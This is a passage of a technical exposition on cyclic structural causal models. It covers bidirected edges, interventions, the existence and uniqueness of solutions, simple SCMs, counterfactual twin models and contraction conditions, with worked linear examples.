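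The directed mixed graph depends on how the modeller groups noise terms into exogenous variables, so a modeller should merge only noise terms that are dependent. Suppose x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, with e1 and e2 independent. If the modeller merges e1 and e2 into a single exogenous variable, the definition gives an edge 1 ↔ 2 even though x1 and x2 are independent.

A bidirected edge does not guarantee a correlation either. Let

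x1 = e1 + e2

x2 = e1 − e2

where e1 and e2 are independent standard normal variables. Both are parents of x1 and x2, so the graph has the edge 1 ↔ 2. But the contributions of e1 and e2 to the covariance cancel, and x1 and x2 are independent. (For linear models, the supplement describes bidirected edges by means of a matrix product whose entry for this pair is 0. A modeller who checked only that entry would miss the edge, so it is safer to look for a noise variable with nonzero coefficients in both equations.)

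Many authors draw a bidirected edge to mean that two equations have correlated noise terms. In linear models this is nearly equivalent to shared noise. In the model x1 = e1 + e3 and x2 = b·x1 + c·e3 + e2, the noise in the second equation adds up to c·e3 + e2, whatever x1 is. A modeller can treat that sum as one noise term, correlated with the noise term e1 + e3 of the first equation, without changing the predictions.

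In nonlinear models, noise terms cannot always be combined into one per equation. In the earlier counterexample, with x1 = e1 + e3 and x2 = x1·e3 + e2, the shared noise e3 has a larger effect on x2 when x1 is far from zero, so e3 and e2 do not combine into the same sum for every x1. The rival model with one noise term per equation therefore cannot match it, even though both models have the directed mixed graph 1 → 2 and 1 ↔ 2.

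That result depends on requiring x2 to always increase with its own noise in the rival model. Without this requirement, a modeller could encode e2 and e3 in a single real number, for example by interleaving their digits, and have the equation for x2 decode them. Such an equation would be valid but highly irregular, and no one would fit it to data. The counterexample therefore shows a limit of well-behaved models with correlated noise. Merging noise terms is unaffected because it keeps e2 and e3 as separate components.

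### Listed noise and private noise

Some researchers draw bidirected edges from listed sets of noise variables instead of deriving them from the equations. In *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, Xu and Zhang (2025) give each variable a set of endogenous parents and a set of noise variables, and they draw a bidirected edge between two variables if their noise sets overlap. The paper studies how to choose experiments that reveal a graph with both cycles and hidden common causes. In one example, global warming thaws permafrost, which releases greenhouse gases that cause more warming, while unmeasured environmental factors may affect both the warming and the thaw.

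Drawing bidirected edges from the listed noise variables gives the same edges as the definition of Bongers and colleagues if every listed noise variable is a genuine parent, but can give extra edges otherwise. For example, the equation x1 = 0·e1² is equivalent to the first equation of the five-variable model when α is 0. If the modeller lists e1 for both x1 and x2, the graph has an edge 1 ↔ 2, even though x1 is always 0. No experiment could detect such an edge, which matters when designing experiments.

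Research on causal games usually rules out bidirected edges by assumption. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) assumes for simplicity that each endogenous variable has exactly one exogenous parent of its own and that the exogenous variables are independent, so no two endogenous variables can share noise.

In the appendix to *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an SCM so that each endogenous variable has its own noise variable, but they do not require the noise variables to be independent. Their causal graph has only arrows, so it would not show any dependence between noise variables. An experiment that fixes every variable but one can still show how that variable responds to the others, because its own noise has the same distribution whether or not it depends on the other noise variables. But a reader who used the graph to infer which variables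 are independent could be wrong. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition of causal games by requiring mutually independent noise.

A modeller who follows this convention has to give every common cause its own node. In the mouse example, the mouse may slip on ice, and the cheese may be on the left or the right. If the same person places the ice and the cheese, slipping may be related to the cheese's location. The modeller would then have to add that person's choice to the game as a variable, with arrows to the mouse's position and utility.

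For games, this is often the better choice anyway. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that decides whether to hire the worker. The worker's temperament, hard-working or lazy, affects both payoffs. The worker can observe it when deciding, but the firm's hiring system has no access to it. Projecting temperament out of the graph would leave three bidirected edges, one between each pair of the worker's decision, the worker's payoff and the firm's payoff. The graph would no longer show that a single hidden factor affects all three, or that the worker can observe it.

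Other work on agents handles shared noise differently. *Equilibrium Causal Games* adds explicit nodes for hidden sources where necessary, so that every dependence on noise appears in the graph. In the models of Jørgensen and colleagues, the mechanism variables have no noise, so bidirected edges cannot connect them.

### How an intervention edits the graph

A perfect intervention removes all arrows into the variables it fixes and every bidirected edge that touches those variables. A bidirected edge has an arrowhead at each end, so fixing either endpoint removes it.

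Take do(X3 = 1) in the five-variable model. The intervention removes 4 → 3 and 3 ↔ 4, leaving

1 → 1, 1 → 2, 3 → 2, 4 → 2, 2 → 4, 4 → 5, 1 ↔ 2

The long cycle through 3 is gone, but 2 → 4 → 2 remains. Fixing X4 as well removes 2 → 4 and leaves the self-cycle at 1 as the only cycle. In the augmented graph, do(X3 = 1) removes e2 → 3 but keeps e2 → 4, because e2 still affects X4. The directed mixed graph cannot show this effect, because e2 now has only one child.

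Bongers and colleagues prove that editing their graphs always gives the same result as changing the equations and drawing the graph again, as Makhija proves for acyclic graphs. This holds for the augmented graph because a variable fixed at a constant has no parents, while the other variables keep their equations and therefore their parents. The result for the directed mixed graph then follows from the latent projection, because projecting out the noise and removing the edges into a fixed variable give the same graph in either order.

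The result holds for every perfect intervention, whatever constant is chosen and even if the equations have no solution. For example, the model under do(X3 = 1) has no solution, but its graph is still well defined.

Xu and Zhang instead intervene by setting each target to a random value independent of everything else, which removes the same edges. In an augmented graph, each target would gain a new noise parent, but no other variable shares that noise, so the directed mixed graph would not change further.

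A model with one shared source and a model with three pairwise sources can also look the same under intervention. If an experimenter fixes X1, then X2 and X3 still share a source in both models, and the graph has the single edge 2 ↔ 3. Both models can produce the same joint behaviours of X2 and X3 in this experiment. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to observe all three variables without fixing any.

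## What a solution is, and when there is none, one or many

A modeller can draw the graph of an SCM without solving its equations, but predicting data also requires values for the endogenous variables that satisfy every equation at once, whatever values the noise takes. Because the noise is random, a solution consists of random variables rather than fixed numbers.

### The definition

Bongers and colleagues define a solution of an SCM as a pair of random variables (X, E) that meets two conditions:

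- E has the exogenous distribution P_E.
- X = f(X, E) with probability one.

In a solution (X, E), X has one component for each endogenous variable and E has one for each exogenous variable, so each random draw gives a value to every variable in the model. Bongers and colleagues also call X by itself a solution if there is some E for which (X, E) is a solution. The distribution of X is then an observational distribution of the model and describes the data a researcher could collect without intervening. After a perfect intervention, the distribution of a solution of the changed model is an interventional distribution.

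The condition on E prevents a modeller from choosing noise just to make the equations hold. For example, suppose a model has the equation x = x + e, where e is standard normal. If E were always 0, any X would satisfy the equation. But E has to be standard normal, so the equation fails with probability one and the model has no solution.

### None, one or endlessly many

The equations x1 = x2 and x2 = x1 have infinitely many solutions. For any random variable X, the pair (X, X) satisfies both, so every probability distribution on the line x1 = x2 is an observational distribution. If the first equation becomes x1 = x2 + 1, substituting the second gives x1 = x1 + 1. No number satisfies this, so the model has no solution and no observational distribution.

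Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, interprets solutions as equilibria, such as those between supply and demand or between populations of rabbits and wolves. On this interpretation, a system has several solutions if it has several equilibria, and none if it never settles.

Both of these models are special cases of the linear pair from Haavelmo's paper:

x1 = a·x2 + e1

x2 = b·x1 + e2

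Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in x1 gives

(1 − ab)·x1 = e1 + a·e2

If ab is not 1, dividing by 1 − ab gives exactly one value of x1 for each draw of the noise, and x2 follows in the same way:

x1 = (e1 + a·e2)/(1 − ab)

x2 = (e2 + b·e1)/(1 − ab)

For example, let a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. Then 1 − ab = 0.8, so x1 = 1.25·e1 + 0.625·e2 and x2 = 0.5·e1 + 1.25·e2. If e1 = 4 and e2 = 8, then x1 = 10 and x2 = 12. These values satisfy the original equations, since 0.5·12 + 4 = 10 and 0.4·10 + 8 = 12.

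The reduced form expresses the variables in terms of noise alone. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) points out that it obscures the causal relations. In this example, the reduced-form formula for x2 does not contain x1, although fixing x1 at a new value would change x2.

The solution also shows how far a regression slope can be from b. If e1 and e2 are independent standard normal variables, x1 has variance 1.953 and covariance 1.406 with x2, so regressing x2 on x1 gives a slope of 0.72. But when an experimenter raises x1 by one unit, x2 rises by only b = 0.4.

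If ab = 1, the left-hand side is 0 and the equations hold only when e1 + a·e2 = 0. Since e1 and e2 are independent, this holds with probability one only if both are constant. So there is no solution with normal noise, but if both noise terms are fixed at 0, any value of x1 gives a solution.

### A solution that updating does not reach

The equations can naturally be read as instructions for updating, where we put starting values into the right-hand sides, then put the results back in, and so on. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4, e1 = 4 and e2 = 8, updating both variables together from (0, 0) gives (4, 8), (8, 9.6), (8.8, 11.2) and (9.6, 11.52), approaching the solution (10, 12). The distance to the solution shrinks to a fifth every two rounds, because ab = 0.2.

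Now let a = b = 2 and e1 = e2 = 3. Then ab = 4, so the model has exactly one solution, x1 = x2 = −3. But updating from (0, 0) gives (3, 3), (9, 9), (21, 21) and (45, 45). The distance from −3 doubles in each round, so the values never reach the solution unless they start there.

Updating can also cycle without reaching a solution. One of Halpern's examples amounts to the equations X = Y and Y = −X, whose only solution is X = Y = 0. Starting from (1, 1), updating gives (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and then back to (1, 1).

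For a linear model, let B be the coefficient matrix, whose entry B_ij is the coefficient of x_j in the equation for x_i. *Equilibrium Causal Games* states that updating converges from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For the linear pair, the spectral radius is the square root of |ab|, so the condition is that |ab| is below 1.

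The study of data augmentation uses a stricter condition, that the spectral norm of the matrix is below 1. This is sufficient for updating to converge, but not necessary. With a = 4 and b = 0.1, the spectral norm is 4, but updating still converges because ab is 0.4, which is below 1.

When updating converges, the factor 1/(1 − ab) in the solution equals the sum 1 + ab + (ab)² + …. The first term is the direct effect of e1 on x1, the second is the effect added by one trip around the loop, and so on. With ab = 0.2, the sum is 1.25. With ab = 4, the sum 1 + 4 + 16 + … diverges, but the factor is −1/3. Raising e1 therefore lowers x1 in that model's only solution, even though e1 has a positive sign in the equation for x1.

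The definition of Bongers and colleagues requires only that the equations hold, so the solution for a = b = 2 counts. An SCM does not describe how the system changes over time, so a modeller who uses solutions to predict where a system settles needs a separate reason to think it reaches one.

For nonlinear models, *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* gives a condition that guarantees a unique solution and convergence. It requires the mechanism f to be a contraction, meaning that for some number κ below 1, applying f to any two points with the same noise leaves them at most κ times as far apart as before. Two different solutions for the same noise would contradict this, because f leaves each one unchanged and so does not bring them closer together. The condition is stronger than necessary, and the pair with a = 4 and b = 0.1 fails it in all the distance measures the paper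 considers.

### Solution functions

The formulas for the linear pair give the values of the endogenous variables in terms of the noise values. Bongers and colleagues call such a rule a solution function. They define it for any subset O of the endogenous variables, so that a modeller can study one part of a system separately.

The equations of O form a subsystem. Its inputs are the parents of O that lie outside O, together with the noise variables that are parents of O. A solution function g_O is a measurable function of these inputs such that, for almost every e and for all x,

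x_O = g_O(x_pa(O)∖O, e_pa(O)) implies x_O = f_O(x, e)

Here x_O stands for the values of the variables in O, and f_O for their mechanisms. The formula means that the values computed by g_O always satisfy the equations of O. If at least one such function exists, the model is solvable with respect to O.

The model is uniquely solvable with respect to O if "implies" can be replaced by "if and only if". The values computed by g_O are then the only ones that satisfy the equations of O. When "with respect to" is omitted, "solvable" and "uniquely solvable" refer to the whole set of endogenous variables.

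The first equation of the five-variable model is x1 = x1 − x1² + α·e1². For positive α, each of its two roots is a solution function for {1}, so the model is solvable but not uniquely solvable with respect to {1}. For negative α and normal noise, there is no solution function.

A variable has no self-cycle exactly when the model is uniquely solvable with respect to that variable alone. For subsets of two or more variables, a modeller has to check each subset separately, because the result for one generally does not carry over to larger or smaller subsets.

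Bongers and colleagues show this with an example that has three variables and no noise:

- The equation for x1 is x1 = 1 if x2 = 1, and x1 = x1 + 1 otherwise.
- The equation for x2 is x2 = x2.
- The equation for x3 is x3 = 1 if x2 = −1, and x3 = x3 + 1 otherwise.

The first equation can hold only if x2 = 1, so the subset {1, 2} has the unique solution x1 = x2 = 1. The third equation can hold only if x2 = −1, so the subset {2, 3} has the unique solution x2 = −1, x3 = 1. The whole model has no solution, because x2 cannot be both 1 and −1.

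### When a solution exists

Theorem 3.2 of Bongers and colleagues states that the following three conditions are equivalent:

1. The SCM has a solution.
2. For almost every noise value e, some x satisfies the structural equations x = f(x, e).
3. The SCM is solvable, meaning that it has a measurable solution function for all its endogenous variables together.

Condition 2 is the easiest to check because it involves only ordinary algebra, one noise value at a time. Two steps of the proof are short. If a solution exists, it satisfies the equations with probability one, so for almost every noise value some x must solve them. If a solution function g exists, drawing E from P_E and setting X = g(E) gives a solution.

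The remaining step, from condition 2 to condition 3, is harder. Under condition 2, a suitable x exists for almost every e, but a solution function must assign one such x to each of these e, and the assignment must be measurable. If α is 1 in the equation above, x1 can be either |e1| or −|e1|. Choosing the positive value when e1 lies in some set A and the negative value otherwise satisfies the equation for every e1. But if A is not measurable, the event that x1 is positive has no probability, so x1 is not a random variable.

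In this example, always choosing the positive value avoids the problem, but other models may have no such obvious rule. Bongers and colleagues therefore use a measurable selection theorem. They first show that the pairs (e, x) that satisfy the equations form a measurable set. The theorem then gives a measurable function g such that x = g(e) satisfies the equations for almost every e.

The problem is even harder for a subset O, because the inputs include other endogenous variables, which have no given probability distribution. The proof can ignore a negligible set of noise values, but it must cover every value of these other variables. Bongers and colleagues therefore add the condition that, for almost every e and all values of the variables outside O, the set of suitable values for O is nonempty and σ-compact, meaning a union of countably many compact sets. Every finite set and every closed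 set in ordinary Euclidean space is σ-compact, so most models that a researcher would write down satisfy the σ-compactness requirement.

When the structural equations define a contraction, we can prove without a selection theorem that the solution is a measurable function of the inputs. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* starts from a constant value and applies the equations repeatedly. Each iterate is a measurable function of the inputs, so their limit, the solution, is too.

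Condition 2 requires the equations to hold for almost every noise draw, so a model has no solution if they can be satisfied for only some draws. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) gives an example with two variables that take the values 0 and 1. The first copies the second. The second copies the first if a fair coin u is 0 and takes the opposite value if u is 1. When u = 0, two pairs of values satisfy the equations, (0, 0) and (1, 1). When u = 1, no pair does. The average number of suitable pairs is exactly one, but the model has no solution in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, because the equations cannot be satisfied for half of the noise draws. Ferradini and colleagues have a different rule that still assigns a distribution to this model.

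### Random mixtures

Every model with a solution has at least one in which X is a function of the noise, but it may also have others. Bongers and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one equation and no noise:

x = x − x² + 1

The equation holds when x² = 1, so x is 1 or −1. Without noise, a solution function has no inputs, so the only two solution functions are the constants 1 and −1.

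Let X be 1 or −1 depending on a coin toss. Either way the equation holds, so X is a solution. But neither solution function gives X, since each is constant. The randomness in X comes from the coin, which is not part of the model.

The coin can have any bias, so for every p between 0 and 1 the model has a solution that equals 1 with probability p. The model therefore has infinitely many observational distributions, even though only two values satisfy the equation. A researcher might see such a mixture in a population where some individuals have settled in one state and some in the other, for reasons outside the model.

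The same applies to the five-variable model with positive α. Bongers and colleagues mention two observational distributions, one for each sign of x1. Choosing the sign at random gives many more.

### When the solution is unique

By Theorem 3.6 of Bongers and colleagues, a model is uniquely solvable with respect to a subset O if and only if, for almost every e and all values of the variables outside O, exactly one choice of values for O satisfies the equations of O. A modeller does not need to check measurability separately, because a single point is always σ-compact.

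By the same theorem, a uniquely solvable SCM has a solution, and all its solutions have the same observational distribution. To see why, let g be the solution function for the whole model. With probability one, g(E) is the only value that satisfies the equations, so every solution X equals g(E). This rules out mixtures, which would need more than one value to choose from at random.

For subsets, the words "for all values" make the condition stricter than it may seem. Consider a model with independent standard normal noise:

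x1 = e1

x2 = e2

x3 = x1·x4 + e3

x4 = x2·x3 + e4

The last two equations give (1 − x1·x2)·x3 = e3 + x1·e4. In the whole model, x1·x2 equals e1·e2, which is 1 with probability zero, so the model is uniquely solvable. Under the definition of Bongers and colleagues, it is not uniquely solvable with respect to the subset {3, 4}, although they say it is for every subset. For this subset, x1 and x2 are inputs that can take any value. If both are 1, the equations require e3 + e4 = 0, which has probability zero. Setting x1 and x2 to 1 in an experiment would therefore give a model with no solution.

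The subset {1, 3, 4} has only one endogenous input, x2. For any fixed x2, the product e1·x2 is 1 with probability zero, so the model has a unique solution under do(X2 = ξ) for every constant ξ. But for every nonzero e1, the equations have no unique solution when x2 = 1/e1. These failures cannot all be confined to a negligible set of noise values, so the model is not uniquely solvable with respect to {1, 3, 4}.

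*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) treats this requirement as too strict. It studies systems in which each variable is a whole random path through time, and notes that Bongers and colleagues require existence and uniqueness to hold outside a single negligible set that works for all inputs. The paper replaces this requirement with a weaker condition, "essential unique solvability", and proves that the observational and interventional distributions are still unique.

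### The test for linear models

In a linear SCM, each mechanism is a weighted sum of endogenous and exogenous variables. Let L be a subset of the endogenous variables, and let B_LL be the part of the coefficient matrix B that has only the rows and columns of L. Bongers and colleagues show that the model is uniquely solvable with respect to L if and only if the matrix

I − B_LL

is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. This follows from moving all the terms in x_L to the left-hand side, which gives (I − B_LL)·x_L = r, where r collects the noise and the variables outside L.

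A square matrix is invertible exactly when its determinant is not zero. For the linear pair, I − B has rows (1, −a) and (−b, 1), so its determinant is 1 − ab. For a single variable, the matrix is the number 1 − B_ii, so it is invertible unless B_ii = 1, which is the condition for a self-cycle.

The test does not depend on the noise distribution or the values of the variables outside L. If the matrix is not invertible, those do matter, and for each r either no values of x_L satisfy the equations or infinitely many do. So the equations of a linear model, unlike x² = 1, are never satisfied by exactly two points.

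### How an intervention can destroy a solution

Many definitions of SCMs require the structural equations to have a unique solution. Bongers and colleagues point out that this is not enough to guarantee a unique distribution after an intervention. Variables 2, 3 and 4 of the five-variable model show why. Leaving out x1, their equations are

x2 = x3 + x4 + e1

x3 = −x4 + e2

x4 = x2 + e2

The second equation gives x3 + x4 = e2. Substituting this into the first gives x2 = e1 + e2, and then x4 = e1 + 2·e2 and x3 = −e1 − e2. Each draw of the noise gives exactly one solution.

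Now suppose an experimenter sets x3 to 1. The equations for x2 and x4 become

x2 = 1 + x4 + e1

x4 = x2 + e2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x2 = 1 + x2 + e1 + e2, so x2 cancels and 0 = 1 + e1 + e2 remains. With normal noise, this equation holds with probability zero, so the changed model has no solution.

The result comes from two loops in the graph. Going round 2 → 4 → 2 multiplies a change in x2 by 1, and going round 2 → 4 → 3 → 2 multiplies it by −1, so the two effects cancel. Fixing x3 cuts the second loop, and the first then returns every change in x2 unchanged. Ruling out self-cycles would not prevent the problem, because none of the three variables has one.

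A further intervention can restore the solution. If the experimenter also sets x4 to 1, then x2 = 2 + e1. An intervention can also give a solution to a model that had none. The equations x1 = x2 + 1 and x2 = x1 contradict each other, but do(X1 = 5) replaces the first with x1 = 5, so x2 = 5.

In another example, the same model can lose its solution or gain extra ones, depending on which variable the experimenter fixes. Bongers and colleagues use these equations, without noise:

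- The equation for x1 is x1 = x1 + x1² − x2 + 1, which is equivalent to x1² = x2 − 1.
- The equation for x2 is x2 = 1 if x1 = 0, and x2 = x2 + 1 otherwise.

The only solution is x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. If the experimenter sets x1 to any value other than 0, the equation for x2 becomes x2 = x2 + 1 and there is no solution. If the experimenter sets x2 to 5, then x1 can be 2 or −2, or a random mixture of the two.

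Proposition 3.8 of Bongers and colleagues gives a condition under which an intervention preserves solvability with respect to a subset of variables. Suppose the model is uniquely solvable with respect to a subset O, and an experimenter fixes a set of variables outside O that includes all the endogenous inputs of O. The changed model is then uniquely solvable with respect to O and the fixed variables together. The same holds with "solvable" in place of "uniquely solvable". The proof puts the chosen constants into the solution function g_O. If the experimenter fixes every variable outside O, the result covers the whole model. Otherwise, the remaining variables may have no solution.

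To check a planned intervention, a modeller therefore looks at the variables that the experimenter leaves alone. The earlier market model with price, demand and supply is a good test case because its price equation has a self-cycle. With β_D and β_S again as the price coefficients of demand and supply, the linear test gives:

| Fixed variables | Remaining variables | Determinant of I − B_LL | Solutions |
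|---|---|---|---|
| None | Price, demand, supply | β_S − β_D | One |
| Price | Demand, supply | 1 | One |
| Supply | Price, demand | −β_D | One |
| Demand | Price, supply | β_S | One |
| Demand and supply | Price | 0 | None, or any price |

With supply fixed at s, demand must equal s, so the price is (s − e_D)/β_D. Since β_D is negative, a larger supply lowers the price. Among the interventions in the table, only fixing both quantities leaves the model without a unique solution, because neither quantity then depends on the price.

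The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the model where x1² = x2 − 1, the subset {1} is not uniquely solvable, because most values of x2 allow two values of x1 or none. But do(X2 = 1) still gives a unique solution, x1 = 0. Guaranteeing a unique solution under every perfect intervention requires unique solvability with respect to every subset. SCMs with this property are called simple.

### The notion used in research on agents

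*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., Appendix A.2) follows Bongers et al. in defining a solution as random variables that satisfy the structural equations and whose noise terms have the distribution the model specifies. It also assumes that exactly one solution exists, with or without interventions.

Kenton and colleagues need this assumption to define a potential response, the value a variable would take under a given intervention, as a function of the noise. With several solutions, the noise would not determine that value. Their endogenous variables have finitely many possible values, so the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the noise values that lead to it.

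The assumption does not fit well with a remark in the paper's discussion, where Kenton and colleagues say that the possibility of zero, one or multiple solutions reflects the multiple equilibria of some games. Their formal definitions exclude models with no solution or several solutions, so a game with two equilibria fits the framework only if the modeller adds a rule that selects one.

Jørgensen and colleagues do not assume that the equations for their mechanism variables have a unique solution. Because these variables have no noise, Jørgensen and colleagues define a solution as a single point that satisfies all the equations, and they work with the set of all such points, before or after an intervention. A random variable that takes one of two solutions by coin toss is therefore not a solution under their definition, though Bongers and colleagues would count it as one.

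## Requiring one solution for every subsystem

Many researchers who use cyclic models rule out missing and multiple solutions by working only with simple SCMs, in which any set of equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, whatever values the other variables take. Bongers and colleagues, who introduced the class, call it a "convenient and practical extension" of acyclic models. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) adopts the restriction because it gives well-defined observational and interventional distributions even with cycles.

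Bongers and colleagues prove that intervening on a simple SCM, hiding some of its variables or building its twin model (explained below) always produces another simple SCM. A modeller can therefore combine these operations in any order without checking for solutions again.

After an intervention, the equations for any set of variables still have exactly one solution for every choice of values of the variables outside the set. The variables in the set that the experimenter fixed have constant values. The others keep their old equations, which had exactly one solution for every choice of values of the remaining variables, including these constants.

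### Counterfactuals and the twin model

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* gives an example in which a household's consumption C and income I depend on each other:

C = 0.5·I + 1 + e_C

I = 0.4·C + 0.5 + e_I

A new policy multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and then adds 1. Across the population, average consumption rises from 1.56 to 2.02 and average income from 1.13 to 2.05. But suppose we want to know what the policy would have done for one household with consumption 1.6 and income 1.

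A twin model answers such questions. It has two copies of every endogenous variable and its equation, but only one set of noise variables, which both copies share. If f is the original mechanism, the mechanism of the twin model is

f̃(x, x′, e) = (f(x, e), f(x′, e))

The first copy represents what happened and the second what would have happened. A modeller can intervene on either copy, and the joint distribution of the two copies is then a counterfactual distribution. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced this two-copy construction in 1994.

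In the example, the first copy tells us the household's noise values, e_C = 1.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 and e_I = 1 − 0.64 − 0.5 = −0.14. Putting these into the second copy gives

C′ = 0.5·I′ + 1.1

I′ = 0.8·(0.4·C′ + 0.36) + 1

The only solution is C′ ≈ 2.08 and I′ ≈ 1.95, so the policy would have raised this household's consumption by about 0.48. This calculation follows Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals: infer the noise from what happened, change the equations, and solve them with the same noise. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves that for simple SCMs with a joint noise density, this procedure and the twin model give the same distribution after any perfect intervention.

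The twin of a simple SCM is simple because its two copies share only noise. Any subset of the twin's equations splits into a part from each copy, and each part has exactly one solution.

A counterfactual can also have a single answer in a model that is not simple. Bongers and colleagues show this with the market model in which price has a self-cycle. Suppose a regulator sets supply to 10, the price turns out to be 5, and β_D, the coefficient of price in the demand equation, is −2. Demand must equal supply, so the demand noise is 10 + 2·5 = 20. If the regulator had set supply to 14, the price p′ would have satisfied 14 = −2p′ + 20, so p′ = 3.

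Simplicity ensures that a model has one answer to each counterfactual question, but data may not be enough to determine which model is right. In an example that Bongers and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, each patient has two noise terms, the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. Both are standard normal, and their correlation is ρ. If an untreated patient had outcome c, the outcome with treatment would have had mean ρ·c. But a randomised trial measures only one outcome per patient, so it provides no information about ρ. The example has no cycles, so the problem does not depend on them.

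### Hiding variables

A modeller may want to leave out variables that nobody measures. Hiding them in an SCM is called marginalisation. Bongers and colleagues define it for any subset L with respect to which the model is uniquely solvable. The modeller solves the equations of L and substitutes the solution function into the remaining equations:

f̃(x_O, e) = f_O(g_L(x_pa(L)∖L, e_pa(L)), x_O, e)

Here O is the set of variables that stay and g_L is the solution function for L.

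For example, with three masses instead of two between walls at 0 and L, the earlier spring model becomes

Q1 = Q2/2

Q2 = (Q1 + Q3)/2

Q3 = (Q2 + L)/2

To hide the middle mass, we substitute its equation into the other two and simplify:

Q1 = Q3/3

Q3 = Q1/3 + 2L/3

The smaller model gives the correct resting positions, L/4 and 3L/4. If an experimenter intervenes by clamping the first mass at ξ, the third settles two thirds of the way from ξ to the far wall in both models. Bongers and colleagues prove in general that the original model and the smaller one agree on all observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of the remaining variables. The smaller model can no longer describe an experiment that clamps the middle mass.

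Without a solution for the hidden variables, this kind of reduction can be impossible. Bongers and colleagues give an example without noise:

x1 = x1 + x2 + x3

x2 = x2

x3 = 0

The first equation holds exactly when x2 + x3 = 0. If x2 and x3 are both set to 1, the full model has no solution. But an SCM with only x2 and x3 always has a solution once both are fixed, so no such SCM can match the full model. Although x1 influences neither x2 nor x3, its equation restricts which values they can take together.

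Unique solvability is sufficient for hiding variables but not necessary. For example, a variable with the equation x4 = x4 can take any value, but if no other equation uses it, a modeller can delete it without affecting the other variables.

### Conditions that a modeller can check

Every acyclic SCM is simple, because a modeller can solve any subset of its equations one variable at a time.

A linear SCM is simple if and only if the matrix I − B_LL is invertible for every subset L. Bongers and colleagues prove that checking only the loops, including single variables, is enough, and that this also holds for nonlinear models. The earlier five-variable model has 31 nonempty subsets but only seven loops: the five single variables, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The matrix is not invertible for {1}, which has a self-cycle, or for {2, 4}, where the determinant is 1 − 1·1 = 0. The failure at {2, 4} is why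 fixing x3 left the model without a solution.

For a row of masses joined by identical springs, the loops are the runs of neighbouring masses. The determinant for a run of k masses is (k + 1)/2^k, which is 1 for one mass, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. It is never zero, so the model is simple. This means that whichever masses an experimenter clamps, the others have exactly one resting position.

It is also sufficient for the spectral radius of B_LL to be below 1 for every L. Checking only the full matrix B is not enough, as this model shows:

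x1 = x1 + x2 + e1

x2 = −x1 − x2 + e2

The full matrix has spectral radius 0, and the model has exactly one solution. But x1 has coefficient 1 in its own equation, which gives it a self-cycle, so the model is not simple.

A contraction is a map that shrinks every distance to at most κ times its size, for some κ below 1. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves that every SCM whose mechanism is a contraction is simple, provided that each variable ranges over a nonempty closed set of real numbers, so a single check of the whole model is enough. If we hold all variables outside a subset fixed, any two candidate points differ only within the subset, so the subset's equations also form a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, they have exactly one solution.

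This works for nonlinear equations, where the matrix test does not apply. Take

x1 = ½·cos(x2) + e1

x2 = ½·cos(x1) + e2

The cosine never changes by more than its input does, so each update at least halves the distance between two points. With both noise terms at 0, four updates from (0, 0) take both variables through 0.5, 0.439, 0.453 and 0.450. Four updates from (10, 10) take them through −0.420, 0.457, 0.449 and 0.450.

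Contraction is stricter than simplicity. The linear pair x1 = 2·x2 + e1 and x2 = 2·x1 + e2 is simple, because its determinants are 1, 1 and −3. As we saw earlier, updating moves the values away from its solution, so simplicity does not guarantee that a system settles. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, treats SCMs as compressed descriptions of processes in time, and needs a separate stability assumption to derive them from those processes.

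### Recent work that relies on unique solutions

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* assumes that the mechanism is a contraction. Its interventions replace a mechanism f_i with a·f_i + b, as in the household example. A perfect intervention is the case a = 0. If every scale factor a is between −1 and 1, the changed mechanism is still a contraction, because scaling by such a factor cannot increase distances. The changed model and its twin are then simple, even after several such interventions in a row.

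Larger factors can leave a model without a unique solution. In the household model, multiplying the income equation by 5 raises the coefficient of consumption from 0.4 to 2. The product of the two coefficients is then 0.5·2 = 1, so the model no longer has a unique solution. With a factor of 3, the product is 0.6 and the model is still simple. The paper's condition for larger factors requires the largest factor times κ to be below 1, so it does not cover the factor of 3, which gives 3·0.5 = 1.5.

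The result depends on contraction; simplicity alone is not enough. Take the pair of equations with coefficients 2 and 2. If we multiply the right-hand side of the first equation by ¼, the coefficients become 0.5 and 2. Their product is 1, so the pair is no longer simple. Simple SCMs are closed under perfect interventions, but this example shows that they are not closed under scaling, even when the scaling weakens an influence.

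*SCOUT*, which learns cyclic graphs from experiments whose targets are unknown, also assumes one solution for each noise draw. It uses models of the form X = f(X) + noise, where f is a neural network, and rescales the network's weights during training to keep f a contraction. Two of its three types of intervention shift or rescale a variable's noise. These leave f unchanged, so a contractive model stays simple. The third type changes the mechanism, and *SCOUT* assumes that the model still has a unique solution afterwards. This assumption is needed even if the old and new mechanisms are both contractions, because combining some equations from one contraction with the rest from another need not give a contraction.

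In tests with contractive synthetic models of ten variables, *SCOUT* recovered the graph almost perfectly after shifts and rescalings. On data from a simulator of gene regulation, it made more mistakes than in those tests but still did better than the rival methods. The paper attributes the extra mistakes to the simulator's mechanism, which need not be contractive. That is plausible, although the two kinds of data also differ in other ways.

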